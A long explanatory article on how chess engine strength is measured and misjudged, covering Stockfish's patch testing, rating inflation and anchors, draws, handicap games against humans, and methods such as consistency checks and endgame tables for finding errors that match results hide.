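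This requires a lot of computation. A game at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move takes about nine minutes on one core, so two tests as long as those of May 2026 would take about two years of processor time. As an alternative, the Stockfish guide allows games at the ordinary long time control with eight processor threads per engine, which also lets the engine search more deeply.

Slow tests also give a patch more chances to pass. If an author could report only the speed that gave the best result, worthless patches would pass more often. The notes on the August network list the failed fast test along with the passes, so a reviewer can see that the gain grows steadily with thinking time and isn't one lucky result among five.

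The developers choose patches in slow games, which favours people who use Stockfish for serious analysis over those who play it at high speed. The comparison with Stockfish 14 suggests that Stockfish's progress has also been greater in slow games. Version 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play level with it in fast games, and about 16 times as much in slow ones.

### Unusual machines and the wrong code

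The mix of volunteers' computers changes from day to day, which can change a test's result even when the engines stay the same. Neural networks run especially fast on processors with a set of instructions called AVX-512. When Stockfish's developers compared Stockfish 11, which had no network, with a version that used one, they measured a larger gain if many machines with these processors were connected. Comparisons between two versions that both use networks should be less sensitive to this.

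A setting called auto-purge can discard a worker's results if they deviate too far from the average. For most patches, this removes results from faulty machines. But a patch that changes how the engine manages its clock, or that acts differently on Windows and Linux, may really help on some computers and hurt on others. Discarding the unusual results would hide the patch's effect, so the guide suggests switching auto-purge off for such patches.

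The way Fishtest runs games can also interfere with the engine. Stockfish normally assigns its threads to particular parts of a large machine. In tests with more than eight threads, this slows the engine on some Windows computers with several processors, because Fishtest runs its games in parallel. Anyone setting up such a test has to turn off this thread assignment first.

A gain may also be real on the test machines but absent elsewhere. In the discussion that Uski started in December 2025, one user posted regression results against Stockfish 17 that had risen from 32 to 45 Elo on one core and from 29 to 40 on eight. Stefan Pohl attributed part of the rise to the speedup from running many copies of the engine on one machine, which doesn't help someone who runs a single copy at home. Testing sites with different set-ups help reveal such differences, though they can also miss gains that other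 users would see.

Finally, people can match a test to the wrong code. In May 2026 Robert Nurnberg reverted a change because the two test results in its description came from different versions of the code. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026), the version that went into Stockfish had passed the slow test for simplifications but failed the fast one. It was also a meaningful change, so it should have been tested against the stricter bounds for improvements. Nurnberg could trace the error because Fishtest keeps a public page for every test, showing the code used.

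## What a rating means, and why ratings inflate

Developers can accept or reject a patch without giving either version a rating. Most other people learn how strong an engine is from its rating, which depends a lot on who measured it and how. For example, Stockfish's developers measured the difference between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18 in their own matches. Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list, tested both versions at three speeds. A hobbyist included both in a February 2026 tournament with five older versions and one derivative.

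| Measurement | Gain of Stockfish 18 over 17 | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's developers | up to 46 Elo | none given |
| Computer Chess Index, 8 s + 0.08 s per move | 31 Elo | none given |
| Computer Chess Index, 60 s + 0.6 s | 10 Elo | none given |
| Computer Chess Index, 144 s + 1.12 s | 27 Elo | none given |
| Hobbyist's tournament | 3 Elo | about 7 |

Some of the spread is due to chance. The developers' matches usually run to tens of thousands of games, so their margin of error is only one or two Elo, though "up to" means they quote their most favourable result. The Index probably has much wider margins. Stockfish 15.1 is rated 9 points below Stockfish 15 at 60 seconds, and Stockfish 15 is rated 7 points below 14.1 at the slowest speed, although the newer version leads at the fastest speed in both cases. If errors of around 10 points are normal, the dip at the middle speed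 may also be due to chance.

But luck can't explain the difference between 3 and 46 Elo. The developers test with openings that favour one side, while the Index uses a balanced book. In slow games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, the unbalanced book more than doubled the measured gap. At the same ratio, 46 Elo would shrink to about 20 with balanced openings, which is in the middle of the Index's figures. In the hobbyist's tournament, 73% of Stockfish 18's games were draws. It played only about a seventh of its 1,176 games against Stockfish 17, and most of the rest against older versions that both Stockfish 17 and 18 beat.

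### Anchors and pools

Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would not change any of the Elo formula's predictions. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo call this property "additive invariance". The overall level of the ratings on a list therefore depends entirely on the list's anchor, which can be one player or a whole group.

A player's rating depends on where the scale is anchored. *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, compiled by a volunteer called AlwaysHasIt, gives four ratings for network 42700 of the engine Leela: 3275 on the project's internal scale, 3492 on the scale of the engine list CCRL, 3617 on that of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), and 3340 on the human FIDE scale. Every Leela network in the table is rated 125 points higher on the TCEC scale than on the CCRL scale, so those two scales differ only in their anchor. The size of a point also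 differs on the FIDE scale, where two networks that are 119 points apart on the CCRL scale are 102 apart.

Human ratings have the same problem. After the queen-for-knight challenge of 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project calculated its bot's performance rating, which is the rating at which a player would be expected to get the score it actually got. For the slower games, the result was about 2614 using the opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2582 using their FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 using their Lichess ratings and 3036 using their Chess.com ratings.

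A rating also depends on its pool, the set of players whose games determine the list. Pohl (2025) rated the engine KomodoDragon 3.3 at 3749 in February 2024 and at 3711 a year later on the same list, with a margin of error of 4 points each time. The engine had not changed, but many of its opponents had, and its score had fallen from 65.0% to 49.7%. Deflation is a fall in ratings like this one, without any change in play, and inflation is a similar rise.

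Over the same year, the rating of the latest Stockfish release on Pohl's list rose 22 points, from 3821 for Stockfish 16 to 3843 for Stockfish 17. But Stockfish's lead over KomodoDragon grew by 60 points, from 72 to 132. The developers put the gain from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17 at up to 46 points.

### The Swedish list and its human anchor

The Swedish association SSDF, whose list AI Impacts used to track progress since 1984, wanted its ratings to be realistic by human standards. SSDF's *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?* explains that the association set the list's level using several hundred serious tournament games between computers and people. The list used the Swedish national scale, which ran about 150 points below the American one.

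The level kept turning out too high. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the association lowered it six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total. It then left the level alone from the summer of 1991 until August 2000, when it took another 100 points off every rating. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, reproduces the chairman's explanation. The level had been based on 337 games that computers played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991, and the association had not managed to arrange any more since. The best programs were doing worse against people than their ratings predicted, and about 100 games from 1997 to 2000 suggested that the list was 100 points too high.

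In the meantime, new programs had earned their ratings against older programs, which had earned theirs against still older ones, back to the machines of the 1980s. If each comparison exaggerated the gain a little, the errors added up. Sonas gave several reasons to expect such exaggeration. A program that searches 17 plies finds everything a 15-ply program finds and more, so it wins easily, but a human opponent isn't looking that far ahead. Programmers could also buy the older programs and search for weaknesses in their opening books. And human players had learned how to play against computers.

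Matches between copies of one engine show how much search depth alone can affect results. In the data that Stockfish's developers publish, searching nine plies instead of eight gains 186 Elo against an otherwise identical copy. Searching 18 plies instead of 17 still gains 52 Elo.

If games between programs exaggerate differences, subtracting 100 points from every program doesn't correct the ratings. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued three months before the change that the top programs' ratings were too high and the bottom ones' too low. Programs had similar strengths, such as short tactics, and similar weaknesses in strategy, so an improvement in one shared strength decided more games between programs than it would against people, who differ in more ways. Tomic proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between programs.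 With 250, a gap of 200 points would become 125. The association's uniform cut brought the top programs closer to the human scale but pushed the weakest ones further below it.

Sonas thought that the list kept drifting after 2000. The best programs of 2003 were rated about 200 points higher on the list than those of three years earlier, but computers' performance against humans rose by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. This supports the claim that the list exaggerated progress against people. Sonas also saw no compelling evidence that computers would soon pull ahead of the top grandmasters, a judgement that looked worse three years later, when Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz.

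The cut also falls in the middle of the series in which AI Impacts found nearly linear progress. Every program lost 100 points overnight in 2000, so the series understates the gain in games between computers around that time. It probably overstates the gain in 2008, because a rating on such a list describes a program together with the machine that runs it. AI Impacts notes that the average program gained 120 points when the association introduced much faster computers, at about the same time as a strong new version of Rybka came out.

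### Gains against close relatives

Leela's early development gives the clearest measurements of how far self-play can mislead. The engine learned from games against itself, and after each update the project rated the new network in quick matches within the same family. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) calls the resulting self-play Elo, with random play at zero, a "crude but fast estimate". Volunteers also tested some networks against other engines. The two ratings for four networks from one training run were:

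| Network | Self-play Elo | Estimate against other engines |
|---|---|---|
| 41400 | 3024 | 3433 |
| 42000 | 3154 | 3487 |
| 42600 | 3244 | 3461 |
| 42700 | 3275 | 3492 |

From the first network to the last, self-play Elo rose by 251 points and the outside estimate by 59. AlwaysHasIt put the error between networks at about 20 points, far too small to explain the difference. Between networks 42000 and 42600, the two ratings moved in opposite directions. In 2018, too, self-play Elo had fallen a long way over some 300 networks while the outside estimates stayed level or rose.

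Networks from the same training run are similar, so a new one can probably gain rating points by exploiting a weakness that its predecessors share and other engines lack. When a project rates each network against others from the same run, many such gains add up to a large rating increase. Leela Chess Zero's *Where do I start?* warns that self-play tends to exaggerate improvement and treats self-play Elo as a sign of whether a training run is healthy.

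Stockfish's ratings seem less inflated. In very fast games among versions 7 to 15, Stockfish 15 finished between 468 and 564 Elo above Stockfish 8, depending on the opening book. The Computer Chess Index puts the gap at 429 points at its fastest speed, though some of the difference between the two sources may come from the opening books and the slightly different speeds. The time allowed matters more, since the Index's gap shrinks to 326 points at 60 seconds and 290 at the slowest speed.

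### Weak opponents and contempt

Near an even score, three extra points in 100 games are worth about 21 Elo. Against a much weaker opponent, they are worth far more. An engine that scores 95% rates 512 points above its opponent, and one that scores 98% rates 676 points above. Two engines could therefore draw a match with each other and still be rated about 160 points apart because one beats weak opponents more reliably.

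Ratings from lopsided matches are also imprecise. Pohl tested the engine Pedone at many strength settings, with 2,000 games for most of the stronger ones. The margin of error was 16 Elo for the setting that scored 53.7% and 75 Elo at full strength, where Pedone scored 99.3%. It dropped just 14 points in those 2,000 full-strength games, and dropping 7 instead would have raised its rating by about 120 Elo.

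The formula may be wrong for large rating differences. An analysis published by FIDE found that human ratings were too spread out, so favourites scored less than the formula predicted. Simulations for 2022 and 2023 suggested that compressing the lower ratings upward, so that none fell below 1400, would have closed about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. Even ratings above 2000 were somewhat too spread out.

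Contempt is an engine setting that affects these scores. It makes the engine value a draw at less than half a point, as if the opponent were weaker. The engine then avoids repetitions and exchanges that lead to draws.

Suppose an engine plays 100 games against weaker opponents, winning 60, drawing 38 and losing 2. It scores 79%, which puts it 230 Elo above them. With contempt, a setting that makes it take risks to avoid draws, it turns 12 of the draws into 10 wins and 2 losses. Its score rises to 83% and its lead grows by 45 points, to 275 Elo. Against an equal opponent, the same risks might turn 12 draws into 5 wins and 7 losses, and lower its rating by 7 Elo. Whether the setting appears to help therefore depends on how strong the other engines on the rating list are.

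Training can produce a similar effect without any such setting. The Leela Chess Zero guide explains that one network may hold Stockfish to draws but also draw too often with weaker engines, while another beats the weaker engines easily but loses badly to Stockfish. The guide gives this as one reason why no network is simply the best.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Each player has a single Elo rating, so the formula can't represent three engines that beat one another in a circle. Suppose A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. If each pair plays the same number of games, all three engines get equal ratings. The formula then predicts 50% for every match, which is off by 10 percentage points.

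Adding a second copy of B to the list gives A two opponents that it beats, which raises A's average score to 53%. B still averages 50%, and C drops to 47%. The list now ranks A first and C last, although their play has not changed and C still beats A.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that games such as chess and Go contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Players can use their early moves as signals. If each side can send *n* bits before the result is settled, we can write 2^*n* strategies that identify themselves in the opening, recognise the opponent, look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. In Go, the cycle can have at least 2^1000 members.

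People would hardly ever play like this, and such strategies are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore proposed that a game's strategies form the shape of a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the amount of cycling. The top is widest among middling players and narrow near perfect play, where there are few different ways to play well. They found this shape in nine games, but with artificial players.

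*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) tested whether this also holds for people, using over a billion human games from two websites. It turned the results and the players' ratings into a table of who beats whom, and counted the three-way cycles at each rating level. Cycles were most common between about 1300 and 1700, where most of the players are, and became less common towards the top.

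If engines follow the same pattern, cycles should be a minor problem at Stockfish's level. In the match data, each Stockfish release from version 7 to version 15 finished ahead of the one before with all three opening books, so development has not gone round in a circle at that scale. But patches gain only one or two Elo, and a cycle too small to notice over several releases could still reverse a result of that size. Larger reversals occur too. Robert Hyatt's change to Crafty gained 30 Elo against the old version but lost a few against other programs.

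Testing against a wider range of opponents reduces the risk. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a training process keeps improving if each new player has to beat every member of a stored population, as long as the population is large enough for the game's cycles. A Stockfish patch has to beat only the current version, but regression tests against older releases and the outside rating lists provide some of the same protection.

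### How draws compress ratings

The match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is strong evidence that the winner was the better engine, even though the score gives a difference of only about 60 Elo. If the engines were equally strong, a given engine would win at least 19 of the 21 decisive games in about one of every 9,000 such matches. Without the draws, the winner's score would be 90%, a difference of 391 Elo.

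Draws also set a ceiling. An engine that draws a share *d* of its games can score at most 1 − *d*/2, even if it never loses:

| Share of draws | Best possible score | Largest possible Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 79% | 60.5% | 74 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3 |

Top engines of similar strength draw nearly every game from balanced openings, so a rating list based on such games will show almost no progress, however much the engines improve. A list based on unbalanced openings can show progress, but the Elo difference then depends on which openings are used.

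Stockfish's developers also use a rating that leaves out level game pairs. It compares the pairs an engine wins with the pairs it loses, and counts a 2–0 result twice:

game-pair rating = 100 × log₁₀(pairs won / pairs lost)

In slow games with the balanced book, Stockfish 17 won 1,196 pairs against Stockfish 14 by 2–0 and 12,279 by 1½–½, for a weighted total of 14,671. It lost 131 by ½–1½ and none by 0–2. The ratio is 112 and the game-pair rating 205. The results with both books and at both speeds were:

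| Stockfish 17 against 14, equal time | Unbalanced book | Balanced book |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, short time control | 165 | 108 |
| Elo, long time control | 164 | 72 |
| Game-pair rating, short time control | 185 | 155 |
| Game-pair rating, long time control | 221 | 205 |

At the long time control, the choice of opening book changes the Elo difference by a factor of 2.3 but the game-pair rating by only 8%. Stockfish's developers call the game-pair rating nearly independent of the book. That is fair for slow games, but in fast games the two books still give game-pair ratings 30 points apart.

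Whether Stockfish improved more in fast or slow games also depends on the scale. In slower games, the new version's lead over Stockfish 14 stays the same or shrinks when measured in Elo, but grows with either book when measured by game pairs. A reader who saw only the Elo figures from the balanced book would conclude that the new version loses much of its advantage in slower games.

### Measuring strength in thinking time

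Testers can use a time handicap to compare two engines without a rating scale. They increase the weaker engine's thinking time until the match is even. An even score means a difference of zero on any rating scale, so the result is the ratio of the two thinking times.

From such matches, the developers got the ratios of about 6 in fast games and 16 in slow ones for Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17. In fast games, Stockfish 14 draws level at a ratio between 4 and 6 with the balanced book, and between 6 and 8 with the unbalanced one. The larger ratio in slow games agrees with the game-pair ratings.

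The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the published matches stop at eight times, but it looks sound. Near the end of the series, each doubling of Stockfish 14's time took roughly 50 points off Stockfish 17's game-pair rating. At eight times, Stockfish 17 still led, rated 50 with one book and 48 with the other, so one more doubling should bring the match level.

Time is also a fairly steady unit. The developers played many Stockfish versions, from 5 to 17.1, against themselves with 20% more time for one side, and the gain was always between 28 and 39 Elo. But a ratio measured at one speed doesn't carry over to another, as the jump from 6 to 16 shows. The method also takes a lot of computing time when the gap is large, because one side has to search for so long.

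### Can 3,600 or 4,000 be a human rating?

Stockfish 18 has ratings of 3553, 3627 and 3665 on the Computer Chess Index, 3692 in *PAWN* and 3803 in the hobbyist's tournament. Some lists put Stockfish 15.1, three years older, above 4000. At most one of these numbers could be right on the human scale, and there is no particular reason to think any of them is.

Suppose a world-class grandmaster rated 2850 plays a long match against Stockfish. If the engine's human rating is 3600, the grandmaster should score about 1.3 points in 100 games, or one draw every 38 games. If it is 4000, the grandmaster should get one draw every 375 games. Measuring such a rare event would take a very long match. But Sonas found that computers did better as a match against one person went on, probably because the human got tired, so the score would also depend on the match's length. The Stockfish guide calls rating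 the engine on a human scale "almost impossible".

Conversions such as AlwaysHasIt's FIDE estimates extrapolate from older, much closer matches between grandmasters and computers. They assume that the relation between engine points and human points stays the same several hundred points higher. SSDF's experience is a reason to doubt that. We can safely conclude from these ratings that Stockfish is far stronger than any human, and stronger than the engines below it on the same list under that list's conditions.

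### What handicap games add

If the engine starts without a piece, humans win or draw often enough to give a measurable result. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the strictest such test so far. Nineteen players met at a chess club on 29 November 2025. Wins and draws earned prize money, and organisers were present to prevent cheating. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed, with one computer handling up to 12 games at once. Leela started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games.

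Leela won 18 of those 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average FIDE rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. Against titled players, its performance rating was 2417. Larry Kaufman attributes the difference to early draws by repetition, which Leela often allows because it plays as if its opponent can compete at these odds. Weaker players take these draws, while stronger ones play on. He may be right, but with so few games each performance rating has a margin of error of more than 100 points, so the difference could also be luck.

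Kaufman estimates that a fair match at this speed would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Leela does much better in blitz. At rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2909. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost blitz matches by 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds. By these scores, the extra handicap was worth about 200 Elo points to Nakamura. This happens to match the gap between Kaufman's two estimates, though Leela had faster hardware in the second match.

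The human ratings in these tests are uncertain too. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating when playing without two knights was only 1743, but three of the five games were against players aged 12 or 13, who were probably stronger than their ratings. Kaufman guesses that the break-even point against established adults is closer to 2000.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the online forum *LessWrong*, makes a similar attempt using many more games. For each handicap, the writer fitted a curve relating Leela's results to its opponents' ratings to estimate the rating at which the score would be even. For the smallest handicaps, too few opponents were strong enough to score evenly, so the curve had to extend beyond the data. The writer guessed that all the estimates were a couple of hundred points too high.

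None of this gives a human rating for Leela on equal terms. To get one, we would have to add the Elo value of the missing rook, which depends on who is playing. Beginners often lose even with an extra rook, while a perfect player would presumably win every time. The handicap results give only a lower limit on Leela's rating, since it would surely do better with the rook than without it.

The bot that plays these games also differs from the version on the engine lists. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a network trained to play a piece down, which beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The bot also uses contempt. The grandmaster Sadler explains that keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than finding the best move, and that Leela often has to make its position even worse to create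 winning chances. Stockfish has no such training, and one player rated around 2100 on Lichess reported beating Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt. One game is weak evidence, but Stockfish may well be weaker than Leela when giving rook odds, even though it leads the rating lists.

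## Finding the mistakes that match results do not show

A match score is an average over the positions that come up in play, so a rare error barely affects it. Suppose an engine misjudges a kind of position that arises once in 10,000 games, and loses a full point each time. The average loss is 0.0001 points per game, or about 0.07 Elo, and a fixed-length match would need more than 20 million games to detect it. But the error matters a great deal to someone analysing that position, or to an opponent who knows how to reach it.

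### Fortresses

In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces has closed every way into its position, so the other side can't use its extra pieces to win. People recognise a fortress by looking for a way in and not finding one. Engines often miss it because the extra pieces are still on the board at the end of every line they search, which keeps the score high. The score falls only when the search reaches the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. When the fortress begins, that draw is 100 plies (moves by one side) away.

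The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that a beginner could judge. White has extra rooks but cannot break through, and Black can move the king back and forth for as long as necessary. Stockfish scored the position as clearly winning for White until the fifty-move draw came within range of its search.

Contrary to the essay, Leela does better on some such positions. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a game between the two engines in April 2025 in which Stockfish scored its own position as an almost certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to close the position, and Stockfish's queen and rooks never got through. The Spectator Australia reports that the game was drawn after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match.

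People misjudge fortresses too. In a 1970 game described in the same column, Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight to lock the board. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took the queen immediately and could only draw, although analysis shows he could have won by waiting.

Programmers know several ways to detect fortresses. One commenter on the essay said Stockfish's developers have not made this a priority because fortresses are rare, every change has to pass Fishtest, and the added strength has not been worth the extra code. A detector that saved half a point in one game out of 2,000 would add 0.17 Elo. If it also slowed the engine by 0.1%, it would lose about 0.21 Elo in fast games and 0.14 in slow ones. It would fail the fast test, and its net gain of about 0.03 Elo in slow games would be too small to detect in any practical number of games.

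Fishtest's rules for ending games early can also hide the error. If both versions score a fortress as hopeless for the defender, Fishtest stops the game and records a loss where there should have been a draw.

The developers do adopt fixes that win games. *Reintroduce late irreversible move extension* (SFisGOD, 2020) brought back a rule "for fortress keeping" that the developers had removed when Stockfish still relied on its hand-written evaluation. With the new neural network, the rule passed its two tests after only 5,352 and 14,416 games. Next Chess Move's *Improve play for closed positions* records a later patch that gradually lowers the engine's score as the fifty-move count rises, so the engine looks sooner for a pawn move that would open the position. The patch also made Stockfish keep more pawns on the board when attacking, and the falling score was meant to reduce the risk of blockades.

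### Two scores that cannot both be right

People can sometimes prove that an engine has misjudged a position without knowing the right answer. If two positions must have the same value and the engine scores them differently, at least one score is wrong. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Their rule is

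if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold

Here *f* is the system under test and the *x*s are its inputs. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. In chess, P might be "these two positions are mirror images" and Q "these two scores are equal". A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but does not show which.

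The difference also gives a minimum size for the error. If both positions have the true value *v*, then

|f(x₁) − v| + |f(x₂) − v| ≥ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|

so at least one of the scores is off by half the difference or more.

Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value of the position.
- **Recommended move.** If the engine's chosen move really is best, playing it should not change the value either. Small changes are acceptable here, because the engine is a little closer to the end of the game.
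- **Colours swapped.** If White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Board turned or reflected.** Without pawns or castling, direction does not matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so the last check used 200,000 randomly generated ones, with the same four pieces for each side. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, enough for superhuman play, and scored each board from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

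| Check | Differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 boards. That check was the most likely to find a large difference, because it compared several versions of each board and recorded the largest gap. Few of those boards would occur in a real game, so the errors would have almost no effect on Leela's match results.

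The recommended-move failures are more worrying because they come from positions that people reached in play. In one, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move was played, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

More search helped, but slowly. When Leela searched 3,200 positions instead of 400, the share of recommended moves that changed the score by more than 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 0.5%. Depending on the threshold, eight times as much search cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The number of failures fell roughly as a power of the amount of search, so at these rates a tenfold reduction would take about 13 to 80 times as much search.

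Random sampling also misses many of the worst errors. Fluri and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm that started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose score changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It swapped pieces between these boards, altered them slightly and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, 0.01% of randomly chosen boards had score differences above 0.75. The genetic algorithm's first run raised this to 0.09%, and one of two repeat runs reached 0.2%. Small differences were less common than in the random sample because the algorithm selected for large ones.

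The researchers also tested two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one using its neural network and the other its hand-written formula. They gave each version enough search to score about 50% against Leela, so a match would have shown little difference between the two. But swapping the colours changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of positions with the network and 0.2% with the formula. The formula version had searched fifty times as many positions. When it searched only as many as the network version, it was about as inconsistent or worse, so the extra search probably explains most of its advantage. These percentages are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish's scores reach the ends of the scale more readily.

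The tests used engine versions from around 2023, and the engines have since become stronger, so the exact rates may no longer apply. A more basic limit is that consistent answers can all be wrong. An engine that scored every position as 0 would pass all four checks. Stockfish could also score a fortress as winning, make a harmless rook move and score the next position as winning too. Swapping the colours might not reveal the error either.

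Repeating the recommended-move check over a long series of moves would eventually expose this mistake, because the score has to fall as the fifty-move draw approaches. The fortress essay describes a similar check on a puzzle. An engine's score contradicted the essayist's judgement that the position was a draw, but when he stepped through the engine's suggested line move by move, the score soon changed to a draw.

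### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues applied the same method to questions where nobody has the answer yet, or where people may never agree on one. They asked two language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast future events, and checked the answers in four ways. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. Rewording a question should not change the forecast. A forecast of the 100-metre world record should not get slower from one year to a later one. And for any events A and B, the laws of probability require

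P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worst partly because its violations were measured as the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just 0.04 counted as a strong violation. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

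Both models are long outdated, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the method can still reveal errors in a forecast for 2040 before then.

Fixing one kind of inconsistency may not fix the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on conditional probabilities. Each increase amounts to only about five questions and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over to these checks. A developer who trains a model to pass a few known checks would need new ones to find out whether it had become more consistent in general.

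For bail decisions, the researchers used the rule that a worse criminal record should not help a suspect. They took data on 1,560 suspects and made ten altered copies of each record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo did not approve bail on one record but approved it on a worse one. Courts can't settle such cases by waiting for the outcome, because if a suspect stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended on release. The rule shows that the model's decisions are inconsistent, though not who should get bail.

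They also used 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test a model that predicts whether the facts of a case amount to a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation". As with the genetic algorithm in chess, searching for weak points revealed far more of them than random sampling did.

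### Endgame tables

For chess positions with few pieces, the right answers are known. Programs work backwards from every possible checkmate to find whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. They store the results in endgame tables, also called tablebases, so a computer can look up a position's value instead of estimating it. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free tables covering all positions with up to seven pieces, the work of Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. A game starts with 32 pieces, so the tables cover only its last stage.

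Stockfish's developers have measured how much their engine gains from six-piece tables in fast games. For these tests they kept the tables in memory, where access is fastest:

| Stockfish version | Gain from the tables |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 Elo |
| 9 | 16.5 Elo |
| 11 | 15.8 Elo |
| 12 | 7.2 Elo |
| 13 | 11.1 Elo |
| 14 | 7.3 Elo |
| 15 | 2.7 Elo |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 Elo. The gain halved when Stockfish 12 introduced the neural network. In a later test of Stockfish 17.1, the developers kept the tables on a fast solid-state disk, which is slower than memory. Over 50,000 games, the copy with the tables was 1.3 Elo ahead, with a margin of error of 1.5, so there was no clear gain.

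Perfect information about endgames therefore does almost nothing to improve match results. By the time an endgame is simple enough for the tables to cover, Stockfish usually plays it well enough or the result is no longer in doubt. Blass (2026), in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, notes that Stockfish often scores such draws 0.00 even without tables. But the tables can still show where an engine goes wrong.

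In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) compared Leela's moves with the tables in all nontrivial endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, such as turning a win into a draw, so winning slowly did not count. Leela's strong network made 47,586 mistakes in 20.7 million positions when it chose moves without search, or about one in 435. With 400 steps of search per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000, and none with three pieces.

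In the endgame of queen against rook, Haque and colleagues grouped positions by how many moves it takes to force mate. The network's remaining errors were more common in groups with fewer positions. The researchers didn't count how often positions from each group had occurred in Leela's training games, but those from the smaller groups probably came up less often there too, giving the network fewer chances to learn them.

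Search could also make Leela's choice worse. In one endgame with a pawn on each side, the network alone preferred the winning pawn move. With up to 1,600 steps of search, Leela chose a king move that only draws, because the network overrated the resulting position. Leela returned to the winning move after about 2,700 steps.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) repeated the comparison with both engines and added a sample of five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish went wrong in only 0.26% of winning positions, but in 87% of those mistakes White was attacking the pawn, which a human player would normally just take.

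This is weak evidence of how Stockfish plays in practice, because its small network is meant to work with a deep search. In the four groups of endgames where Sadmine and colleagues let the engines search 400 positions, both made far fewer mistakes. The tables also count every legal position once, however unlikely, so a 1% error rate doesn't mean an engine spoils 1% of its real endgames.

### Opponents trained to beat one program

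In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

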